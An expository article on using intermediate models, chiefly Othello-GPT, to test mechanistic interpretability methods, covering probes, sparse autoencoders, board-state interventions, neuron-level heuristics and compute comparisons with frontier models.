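# Intermediate testbeds in mechanistic interpretability: from toy networks to frontier language models

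## Why researchers study models between toys and frontier systems

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal workings. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose the shape of the chain and a training procedure, but they don't write the algorithm the network ends up using. The training procedure produces it by repeatedly nudging the parameters towards values that give better predictions. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and they expect that it may widen as models grow.

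The field's clearest explanations are of toy models, which are very small networks, each trained on one artificial task whose correct algorithm is known or nearly known. But people most want to explain frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Researchers have therefore turned to models in between. These include models that predict moves in board games, language models trained only on children's stories, models trained with extra constraints that make their internals easier to read, and ordinary language models small enough to study on a modest budget. How much of what researchers learn from these models holds for larger ones varies a good deal from case to case.

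### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all of these models, large and small, are transformers, and most of them learn by next-token prediction. A token is a unit of input, such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark in a language model, or a single move in a board-game model. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. For example, after the unfinished sentence *Anna said, "The train is late*, a well-trained model should put a fair amount of probability on a closing quotation mark, but very little if the sentence had no opening mark.

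Inside the transformer, every token position has its own vector, a list of $d$ numbers. The vector starts as a learned embedding of the token, then passes through a stack of layers, each containing attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. At the word *late*, an attention head compares a "query" vector from that position with a "key" vector from each position up to and including it. The head turns the matches into weights that sum to one and uses them to average a third set of vectors, the "values", from the same positions. This is how an opening quotation mark several words back can affect the prediction after *late*. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually producing a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function (often setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix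 to get back to $d$ numbers.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Write $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The last vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention and MLP block. A final matrix maps that vector to logits. Because this step is also linear, a researcher can estimate how much any one component added to the score of the closing quotation mark.

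### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. In the example, the obvious candidate is "this word stands inside a quotation". Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected recurrent networks (an older design) by hand in 2015 and 2016 found individual neurons that tracked quotes. In transformers, researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in the space of activations, the numbers that a network computes for a particular input. The product $\phi^\top h$ then measures how strongly the feature is present. Their survey lists both support for this assumption and counterexamples to it, and treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

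In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. The direction for "inside a quotation" may therefore overlap slightly with the direction for "text about railways", and a single neuron may respond to both. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in language models, but they are not conclusive evidence of superposition, because they can also arise in a network with at least as many neurons as features.

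A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a model's activations. Here, they would label thousands of words as inside or outside a quotation and train the classifier on the residual stream at those words. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the activations. High accuracy shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may even compute the property itself. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda gives the extreme case of a probe that extracts the original input and computes the answer from scratch.

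To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output. In ablation, they remove part of the activations, such as the residual stream's component along the quotation direction. In patching, they substitute activations from another input, such as the same sentence without its opening quotation mark. If the probability of a closing mark falls sharply while other predictions barely change, the direction plays a causal role in predicting the closing mark.

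A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. For the quotation mark it might consist of an attention head that fetches the most recent mark, an MLP that writes the "inside" direction if that mark was an opening one, and a later component that raises the logit of the closing mark. (This circuit is an illustration, not a finding.)

With a probe, the researcher has to think of the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no such list. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum,

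$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

over a large learned dictionary of directions $\phi_i$, and its training keeps nearly all the coefficients $\alpha_i$ at zero for any one input. Researchers then look at which texts switch each dictionary item on, and hope that one of them comes on inside quotations and nowhere else. Whether the dictionary matches what the model really uses is hard to say. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features that SAEs extract may be illusory or have no causal role.

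### A known answer or a model that matters

Like SAEs, probes and circuits can yield a neat but wrong picture. The natural remedy is to test a method on a model where somebody already knows what it should find. Such independent knowledge of what a model should contain or compute is a reference answer, often called "ground truth" in the literature.

Researchers can explain toy networks almost completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (to keep the remainder after dividing the sum by 113) and worked out from its weights the trigonometric method it uses. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs, few enough to check an explanation against all of them. But this network lacks most of what makes a language model hard to interpret. It performs one operation in one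 layer, on data with almost no variety, and few features have to share its representational space. A method may work on this network simply because these complications are absent.

Frontier models have the opposite problem. Their internals matter to the people who rely on them, but nobody has a list of their features to check a method's output against. Almost no one can retrain a frontier model to test a hypothesis, and outside researchers often cannot get the weights. Barez and colleagues note that research aiming at complete mechanistic explanations still draws its results mainly from controlled, small-scale settings, and that its transferability to frontier models "remains unclear".

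Nanda describes a tension between toy models, which are tractable but too simple, and real language models, which are messy, and proposes Othello-GPT as a middle ground. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, had trained this transformer to continue transcripts of the board game Othello with legal moves. Its input is only the moves, without the board or the rules. Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise, but it is easy to write a program that computes the contents of every square from the list of moves. Researchers therefore know exactly what the model's representation of the board should contain after each move, if it has one.

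An intermediate testbed is a model richer than a toy but far smaller or narrower than a frontier model, which researchers use to check whether an idea or method holds up under added complexity. Compared with a toy, it has many interacting features, more varied data, and several layers over which a computation can spread. Researchers still have a reference answer and full access to weights and activations, and training takes little enough compute to repeat. Li and colleagues, for example, retrained their model on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves to test whether it had merely memorised sequences. Repeating runs from different seeds (random starting points) also shows whether a result depends on chance.

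Few testbeds fully meet all of these conditions. Researchers can inspect a small language model trained on ordinary text, but they have a reference answer for at most a handful of its behaviours. Even in Othello the reference answer is partial, because the rules determine the board state after each move but not how a network should compute it or what other features it should represent along the way.

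Nanda also gives reasons to be cautious about generalising from Othello to language. Othello is much simpler, with far fewer possible states, and it has a correct solution. Othello-GPT also probably has more parameters than its task requires, whereas language models always have too few. A network with spare parameters plausibly has less need to pack its features together in superposition, so separating features in Othello-GPT may be easier than separating them in a language model, even with the same method.

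### What can carry over

When researchers say that a result "transfers" to larger models, they may mean any of three things. A finding transfers when a mechanism or representation from a smaller model also appears in a larger one. For example, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and report that all seven learned the board layout. This extends the finding to other and larger networks, but not to ordinary text, because the data was still Othello. A method transfers when it still works on the larger model, whatever it finds there. For example, by mid-2024 researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters. A ranking transfers when the method that performs best on the testbed also performs best on larger models. This would happen if the SAE design that best recovers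 an Othello board also outperformed other designs on a frontier model.

A method can transfer to a larger model even when the findings it produced on a smaller one do not. For example, linear probes may work well on a model that has no internal representation of a game board. Two methods may also both work on the larger model but rank in the opposite order.

One reason to expect findings to transfer between models is universality, which Barez and colleagues describe as the hypothesis that models trained independently on similar tasks converge. In the weak form, the models learn the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but may encode them differently. In the strong form, their internal representations also converge. Their survey finds decent support for weak universality and less for strong, so a detailed account of one network may hold only for its own family of models, even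 where the broad algorithm recurs elsewhere.

A ranking of methods is harder to confirm than a finding or a single method, because researchers have to score the competing methods on the large model too, where they have no reference answer. They use substitute measures instead. For SAEs, these include how accurately the dictionary reconstructs the activations and how few items it needs to do so, but a dictionary can score well on either measure and still contain the wrong features. Yet anyone who picks a method because it did best on a testbed is assuming that the ranking carries over to the large model.

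### The distance in numbers

The gap in scale can be estimated from the arithmetic needed for training, which for a transformer is roughly $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about four more operations are needed to calculate how to adjust it.

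Othello-GPT has 8 layers and a residual stream of width 512. A standard layer has about $12d^2$ parameters ($4d^2$ in attention and $8d^2$ in the MLP), which makes 25.2 million for the eight layers, or 25.3 million with the embeddings and other small parts. The larger of its two training sets holds 20 million games of about 59 moves, so a single pass over the data takes

$$6 \times (25.3 \times 10^6) \times (20 \times 10^6 \times 59) \approx 1.8 \times 10^{17}$$

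operations. The modular-addition network has about 227,000 parameters by the same kind of count. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of all the pairs, at three tokens each, for 40,000 passes, which comes to some $6 \times 10^{14}$ operations for the whole run.

The Pythia models are further up the scale. The research group EleutherAI released this suite of open language models in 2023. The original suite ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI trained each model on about 300 billion tokens. At the top of the scale, the largest published estimate of training compute is about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations for xAI's Grok 4, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development.

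| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, whole run | 227,000 | 460 million | $6 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Othello-GPT, one pass over the data | 25.3 million | 1.2 billion | $2 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 160 million | 300 billion | $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 6.9 billion | 300 billion | $1 \times 10^{22}$ |
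| Grok 4, estimate from 2025 | no figure | no figure | $5 \times 10^{26}$ |

Othello-GPT is intermediate in structure much more than in size. Training it for one pass over its data takes about 300 times as much compute as the modular-addition run, but training Grok 4 took nearly three billion times as much compute as that single pass. Even the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters took only about 1/40,000 of Grok 4's training compute.

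The same figures show why retraining a testbed is practical. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100 chip-hours and cost 490 million dollars. At the same rate of work per chip, one H100 would take about five minutes to make a pass over the Othello data. In practice it would take longer, because small networks use the chip inefficiently, but a student could still afford it.

The Grok 4 figure is uncertain because it rests largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Newer models have probably passed it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) already cited it as the largest on 17 September 2025, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Two models far apart in compute may still share a mechanism. But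 a testbed's training compute is fixed, so at that rate the ratio of frontier compute to the testbed's grows about 25-fold every two years. Even if a result carried over to the large models of 2023, researchers therefore have to check it again on their successors.

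## Othello-GPT: a board state inside a move predictor

Othello-GPT could predict moves well either by learning which moves tend to follow others or by computing where the discs are. Researchers have distinguished between these possibilities by comparing its activations with the true board.

### The game and the training data

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game begins with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player who has no such move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

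If the black discs start on D4 and E5 and the white ones on D5 and E4, black can open on C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White can answer on C6, which traps the same disc diagonally between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. The transcript so far is "C5, C6", so D5 doesn't appear in it, although the disc there has changed colour twice. Black now has four legal moves (C7, D6, E3 and F4), and three of them depend on discs whose squares aren't in the transcript.

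Li and colleagues gave their 8-layer transformer a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The tokens began as random vectors, so the network had no built-in information that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on about 112,000 games by championship players, who were trying to win, and another on 20 million synthetic games of legal but otherwise random moves. On games held out from training, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised transcripts can't explain the 0.01% error rate, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

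### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represents the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations after a given layer. Linear probes did poorly. Their error rate never fell below 20.4% on the synthetic version, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network, where even random weights preserve some information about which moves occurred. Non-linear probes, with one hidden layer between the activations and the answer, did far better. At layer 7, their error rate was 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on the untrained one. On the championship version, their lowest error rate was 9.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially non-linear form.

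*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that the non-linear probe may be computing the board state itself rather than reading it from the network's activations. The untrained control is evidence against this, since the same kind of probe recovered little from random activations. But it isn't conclusive, because a trained network might encode the moves in a form that makes the board easier for a probe to compute, without ever computing the board itself. Even if the network does represent the board, it might not use that representation to choose moves.

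Li and colleagues therefore edited the board. They picked one square, changed its contents in the target board $B'$, and adjusted the activation vector $x$ by gradient descent until the probe reported the new board:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures its disagreement with $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The researchers repeated the edit at several successive layers, because later layers still receive unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, the network restored the disc's original colour by the next layer.

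The position after "C5, C6" shows what such an edit should do. If D5 were black instead of white, D6 would no longer be legal because it wouldn't trap anything. B7 and F3 would become legal, each trapping a white disc on the diagonal through D5. A network that uses its internal board should stop predicting D6 and start predicting B7 and F3, even though the moves in its input haven't changed.

To score the edits, Li and colleagues counted the number $N$ of legal moves on the edited board, took the network's top $N$ predictions, and added up the moves wrongly included and wrongly left out. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second test is more convincing because the network can't have learned a response to those boards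 from its training games. Some later part of the network must compute legal moves from the contents of squares.

### Why asking for "mine" and "yours" gave a linear code

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", a linear probe reached only about 75% in their tests, and the non-linear probe reached 98.7%.

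The labels carry the same information about the game, so it may seem odd that one set is easy to read and the other isn't. The difference is whose turn it is. Write $c=+1$ for a black disc and $c=-1$ for a white one. Let $t=+1$ when black is to move and $t=-1$ when white is, and let $m=+1$ for "mine" and $m=-1$ for "yours". A disc is "mine" exactly when its colour matches the player to move, so $m=ct$. Multiplying both sides by $t$, and using $t^2=1$, gives

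$$c = mt.$$

| Player to move | Relative label | Actual colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black ($t=+1$) | mine ($m=+1$) | black |
| Black ($t=+1$) | yours ($m=-1$) | white |
| White ($t=-1$) | mine ($m=+1$) | white |
| White ($t=-1$) | yours ($m=-1$) | black |

A disc is white when exactly one of the two variables is positive. Logicians call this pattern an exclusive-or, and no weighted sum can reproduce it. Suppose a linear probe computes $am+bt+k$ and answers "black" whenever the result is positive. The four rows of the table, in the order first, last, third, second, require

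$$a+b+k>0,\qquad -a-b+k>0,\qquad a-b+k<0,\qquad -a+b+k<0.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $k>0$. Adding the last two gives $k<0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four.

A probe with one hidden layer can compute absolute colour from $m$ and $t$. Two units that set negative inputs to zero can compute $\max(0,m+t)$ and $\max(0,-m-t)$, whose sum is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The suspicion about the non-linear probe was therefore partly right. The probe probably did combine two simpler variables, but the network had already done the harder task of tracking the flips. This derivation only covers a network that stores $m$ and $t$ separately. If Othello-GPT also stored their product in a separate direction, a linear probe for absolute colour would have found it, and the 75% accuracy suggests that Othello-GPT doesn't store it this way.

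In the relative code, when the turn passes, every disc already on the board swaps its label except the ones that have just flipped. In the example, if black continues on F4, the white disc on E4 flips to black while D5 stays white. Both discs were "yours" when black was to move. Now that white is to move, D5 becomes "mine", while E4 is still "yours" because it flipped. This code lets the network use one procedure for both players, since a legal move always traps a line of "your" discs against one of "mine", whichever colour is playing. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, collecting one player's moves and skipping the other's. This is useful additional evidence because it doesn't depend on training a probe.

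The linear representation made editing much simpler. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at that square to the residual stream at each layer, without gradient descent. When they flipped discs, average errors fell from 2.723 to 0.10, close to the 0.12 from the earlier method. They could also erase discs, and errors then fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

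Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probe scores with a "floor", the accuracy a classifier could reach from the moves alone if it knew who had placed each disc but never simulated a flip. The floor is 80% for absolute colours, so the linear black-and-white probe, at 74% in Garg's test, gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. For relative labels the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, covering about nine-tenths of the range between the floor and a perfect score. Garg's non-linear probe for absolute colours covered only 45% of the corresponding range. By the same formula, Li and colleagues' error rate of 1.7% would come to roughly 90%, so this figure depends a good deal on how one builds the probe.

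Separate probes for the 64 squares may still miss part of the organisation. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, which independent probes ignore. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of how the network computes legal moves as two steps, first updating the board and then predicting moves from it. Later tests of this account have given less clear results than the probes.

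### Other sizes, architectures and rules

A finding about one set of weights could be an accident of that training run. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained their own copy of the network and again found, across two seeds, that linear-probe accuracy rises with depth. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, varied the network's size, using one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads. Even the smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves 94.9% of the time, and linear probes could read much of the relative board from it. Probes applied after a given layer did about equally well whether the network had one, four or eight layers in total.

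Hazineh and colleagues' interventions had less uniform results. For a given position, they took two possible next moves, edited the activations after the second move to match the board after the first, and checked whether the network's predictions became those that would follow the first move. This worked mainly in the middle layers of the eight-layer network and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although probe accuracy there was close to its peak. It also failed in the one-layer networks. A four-layer network with one head behaved much like the eight-layer network.

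These results are the best example in the Othello literature of information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use at that point. However, an edit after the only layer of a one-layer network leaves just the final linear map to turn a changed board into changed moves. A failure there shows that the network doesn't compute its moves from the finished board, which is unsurprising. This suggests that a network needs some depth after the board appears to make use of it, and four layers seem to be enough.

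In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested the finding under different rules by training networks of the original size on variants of the game, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. Linear probes recovered "mine", "yours" and "empty" in every variant. When one network learned both ordinary Othello and a variant, a probe direction from the ordinary game could edit the network's internal board state in the variant nearly as well as a direction trained on the variant. This held even for the variant with disappearing discs, where the two sets of directions were only moderately similar (an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, where 1 means identical directions).

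Yuan and Søgaard's survey, the broadest across architectures, provides weaker evidence about the board than its headline claim implies. They tested seven models, from GPT-2 to Mistral, each with and without pretraining on language. When trained on the full synthetic dataset, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Pretraining on language often hurt performance, especially when there were few games to learn from. The results show that several architectures can learn the game's legal moves, but they don't on their own show how the models do it.

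For internal evidence, Yuan and Søgaard used a method they call unsupervised grounding. It compares two models with each other, although "grounding" usually means connecting symbols to the things they stand for, which here would be connecting move tokens to places on a board. The method searches for a linear map $W$ from the first model's final-layer vectors to the second's. The search is unsupervised because it uses no information about which vectors come from the same position in a game. Instead, a separate network is trained to distinguish mapped vectors from the second model's own, and $W$ is adjusted until the network can't. A further step refines the map by matching the closest pairs of vectors. The score is the average cosine similarity between the aligned vectors.

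Yuan and Søgaard report that models achieve "up to 99% accuracy" in this sense, but the unsupervised similarities they tabulate range from 72.6% to 97.2%. A cosine similarity of 97% also does not mean that 97% of squares are right. Two models could have similar geometry because both encode the move number or the last square played, and the alignment never compares either model with the true board. The models in that comparison had also learned from only 20,000 games, and between about 27% and 38% of their top predictions on synthetic games were illegal. The alignment shows that different architectures arrange Othello sequences in similar ways, but the probes and edits of the earlier studies remain better evidence that a network contains a board and uses it.

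### From Othello to language models

Researchers have concluded from this work that predicting the next token can lead a network to build a "world model". Chawla and colleagues define this as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generates the data, which is a weaker requirement than being able to simulate the consequences of actions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that tracks an external state and doesn't just exploit superficial statistics. The Othello result is very strong evidence that this can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens in a network that reads ordinary text, where no small set of exact rules determines the next word.

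The evidence from pretrained language models is mixed, and Garg's floors help show which probes outperform predictions from the text alone. Gurnee and Tegmark had trained probes to predict the coordinates of named places from Llama-2's activations. Short letter sequences in the names already give an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of 0.61 for places around the world, presumably because names hint at language and region. For world and US places, the published probes still recover between 63% and 77% of the variance that the names leave unexplained. This advantage largely disappears within New York City, where the floor is 0.33 and the probes score 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger. Probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations do no better than a classifier that reads the conversation, because the role-played users revealed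 those attributes in their wording.

Garg's most persuasive example involves probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained to separate true statements from false ones. A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers scored 97% on statements about Spanish–English translation. A classifier that saw only the wording scored 49%, no better than guessing, so wording can't easily explain the probe's success. The figures are approximate, because nobody knows the best possible score for these tasks as they do for Othello. They still suggest that language models represent some facts about the world beyond the surface of the text, but this is far less than a complete and exact state like the Othello board.

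Othello-GPT also bears on the linear representation hypothesis, the usual assumption that features are directions, which Nanda and colleagues described in 2023 as controversial and without conclusive support. It was an unusually good test because the first study had seemed to find a counterexample, which disappeared once researchers trained the probe to predict a better variable. But if researchers may relabel a feature until a linear probe works, the hypothesis becomes hard to refute. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this problem themselves, with the example of a neuron that encodes the square of a distance, which can be viewed as either a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for a different quantity. The relabelling in Othello was justified because it also explained the alternating attention heads and made simple edits work.

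For language models, the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a linear direction, looks wrong. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists several counterexamples, including days of the week, which some transformers arrange in a circle. Day $k$ then sits at roughly

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

so that moving forward by a day is a rotation, and no single direction measures "how late in the week" it is. Yet a linear probe could still pick out Thursday, because a straight line can separate any one corner of a heptagon from the other six. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes two claims that people often run together, that models represent features linearly and that later computation can read them linearly. The circle shows why a successful linear probe supports the second claim more directly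 than the first.

A weaker form of the claim has held up better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well enough to be useful. In published experiments, single vectors predict sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and adding or removing those vectors changes the corresponding behaviour. Editing Othello-GPT's board state answered sceptics of probes in the same way, but those edits can be checked more thoroughly. A short program can list every move that should become legal or illegal after an edit, so researchers can count the model's mistakes. No such list exists for an edit to a language model's "truth" direction, so researchers can often verify only that the model's behaviour shifted as expected.

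## Othello-GPT: how far the model follows the rules

Editing Othello-GPT's internal board changes the moves it predicts, so the network uses the board. This doesn't explain how it works out the board from a list of moves. It can't work as a programmer's code would, by keeping a board in memory and, for each new move, looking outwards from the played square in all eight directions and flipping the discs the move traps.

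### Why the network can't replay the game

A transformer layer can read only what earlier layers have computed, at its own position in the sequence and at previous ones. Suppose the network updated its board one move at a time, and let $L_t$ be the layer that finishes the board after move $t$. The update for move $t$ needs the finished board from move $t-1$, so it has to happen at least one layer later:

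$$L_t \ge L_{t-1}+1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad L_t \ge t.$$

If the network updated the board one move per layer, its eight layers could track only eight moves of a game that lasts about sixty. So it must rebuild the board largely from scratch at every position, by combining evidence from many moves at once.

### A bag of heuristics

Researchers who analysed the network in 2024 proposed that it does this with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that are each right most of the time and whose contributions add up to a representation of the board. Their best-known example, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also cites, is neuron 421 in the MLP of layer 1 (counting from 0). It activates when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

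A4, B4, C4 and D4 lie in a straight line from the edge of the board. If a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the move most likely trapped those discs against one on D4. All three would then belong to the player who has just moved, which makes them "yours" for the player whose turn comes next. A neuron in layer 0 supplies part of the condition by suppressing neuron 421 if B4 doesn't appear earlier in the transcript. This is a reliable test of whether B4 is occupied, because discs never leave the board in ordinary Othello.

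The rule can still be wrong. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, A4 traps nothing along this line, and C4 may still hold an opposing disc. The neuron pushes the model's representation of C4 toward the wrong player anyway, and later layers have to correct it. Probes show similar corrections on a larger scale, with the represented contents of squares changing back and forth through the early layers before they settle.

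Neuron 421's rule makes mistakes, and it doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, whereas a general rule for flipping would. This is better evidence for heuristics than the many small checks running in parallel, since an exact algorithm can also involve many local checks. For example, a compiled program that loops over the board makes the processor carry out a long series of them. The researchers still couldn't exclude a compact algorithm running alongside the rules they found.

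The word "heuristic" applies less well to the second half of the computation, from board to legal moves. A move is legal if it traps discs along at least one line. Counting every direction and length, there are 960 such line patterns for the 60 playable squares, or 16 per square on average. The network has 16,384 MLP neurons, enough for a separate detector for each pattern, and a complete set of detectors would follow the rules exactly. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 do respond to particular line patterns.

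### Fitting decision trees to neurons

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates the search for such neurons. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The questions could concern the contents of any square, the last move, or which discs that move had flipped. The researchers trained the trees on 6,000 games and allowed at most four questions in a row. They could then read the answers that led to high activation as a rule, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine".

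In layer 5, decision trees explained more than 70% of the activation variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%). Rules of this kind fitted layers 5 and 6 best. Some of the remaining neurons may also follow rules, because four questions are too few to describe a long line. A pattern with three trapped discs, for example, involves five squares. Others probably do something else. The paper cites circuits found by Maar that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't take the form of local rules.

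A good fit only describes when a neuron is active, so the researchers also replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the outputs of the trees fitted to them. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed those neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

A narrower experiment tested individual rules. For each playable square, the researchers chose two patterns that make it legal, a target and a control, and removed the neurons whose trees matched the target. The square's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points in positions containing only the target pattern and 3.1 points in positions containing only the control. The 5- to 10-fold difference reported in the paper's abstract counts only near-total failures and excludes the 16 squares in and around the centre. On the outer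 48 squares, the move fell below 1% of its original probability in 7.7% of cases with the target pattern, compared with 0.76% with the control. The neurons therefore help the network recognise the patterns their rules describe. But in about two-thirds of the target cases on those outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, so the network must have other ways of recognising the same pattern.

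The board itself seems to have no such backup. Whatever mixture of rules the network uses, it stores their results in one shared linear representation. The researchers removed the directions that a linear probe used to read each square after layer 5, then trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three options.

### Two routes to the same board

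A network made of fallible rules might represent the same board differently depending on how the game reached it. In Othello's standard starting position, the mirror image of the one in the earlier example, black has discs on D5 and E4 and white has discs on D4 and E5. Suppose black moves first and the game goes C4, E3, F6, E6, F5. If black swaps F6 and F5, the game goes C4, E3, F5, E6, F6 and reaches the same board. White moves next in both cases, so the same continuations are legal.

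Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this requirement into a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They treat the game as a finite automaton, a system with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. $L^W(q)$ is the set of legal continuations from board $q$, and $L^m(s)$ is the set of continuations the model accepts after transcript $s$. In practice, they count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above 0.01.

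The researchers' compression measure uses two transcripts that lead to the same board. They sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first transcript and check whether it also accepts them after the second. If it rejects any of them, the pair scores zero. The measure therefore detects when a model treats the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it.

The distinction measures use transcripts $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different boards, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $B^W$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and let $B^m$ be the corresponding set according to the model. Then

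$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B^W\cap(L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W|},\qquad
\text{precision}=\frac{|B^m\cap(L^W(q_1)\setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences between the boards that the model captures, and precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real. Vafa and colleagues applied all three measures to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained.

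| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random legal games gets a nearly perfect score. For the network trained on championship games, about 95% of top predictions are legal and a non-linear probe can recover most of the board state, but the network almost never treats two move sequences that lead to the same board as equivalent.

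These results can coexist because a single legal move is weak evidence about the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. Even when a probe can read the board from the activations, other traces of the move order can also affect the output. The researchers found the same combination in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. One predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered its current intersection with 91% accuracy, but the model scored only 0.10 on compression.

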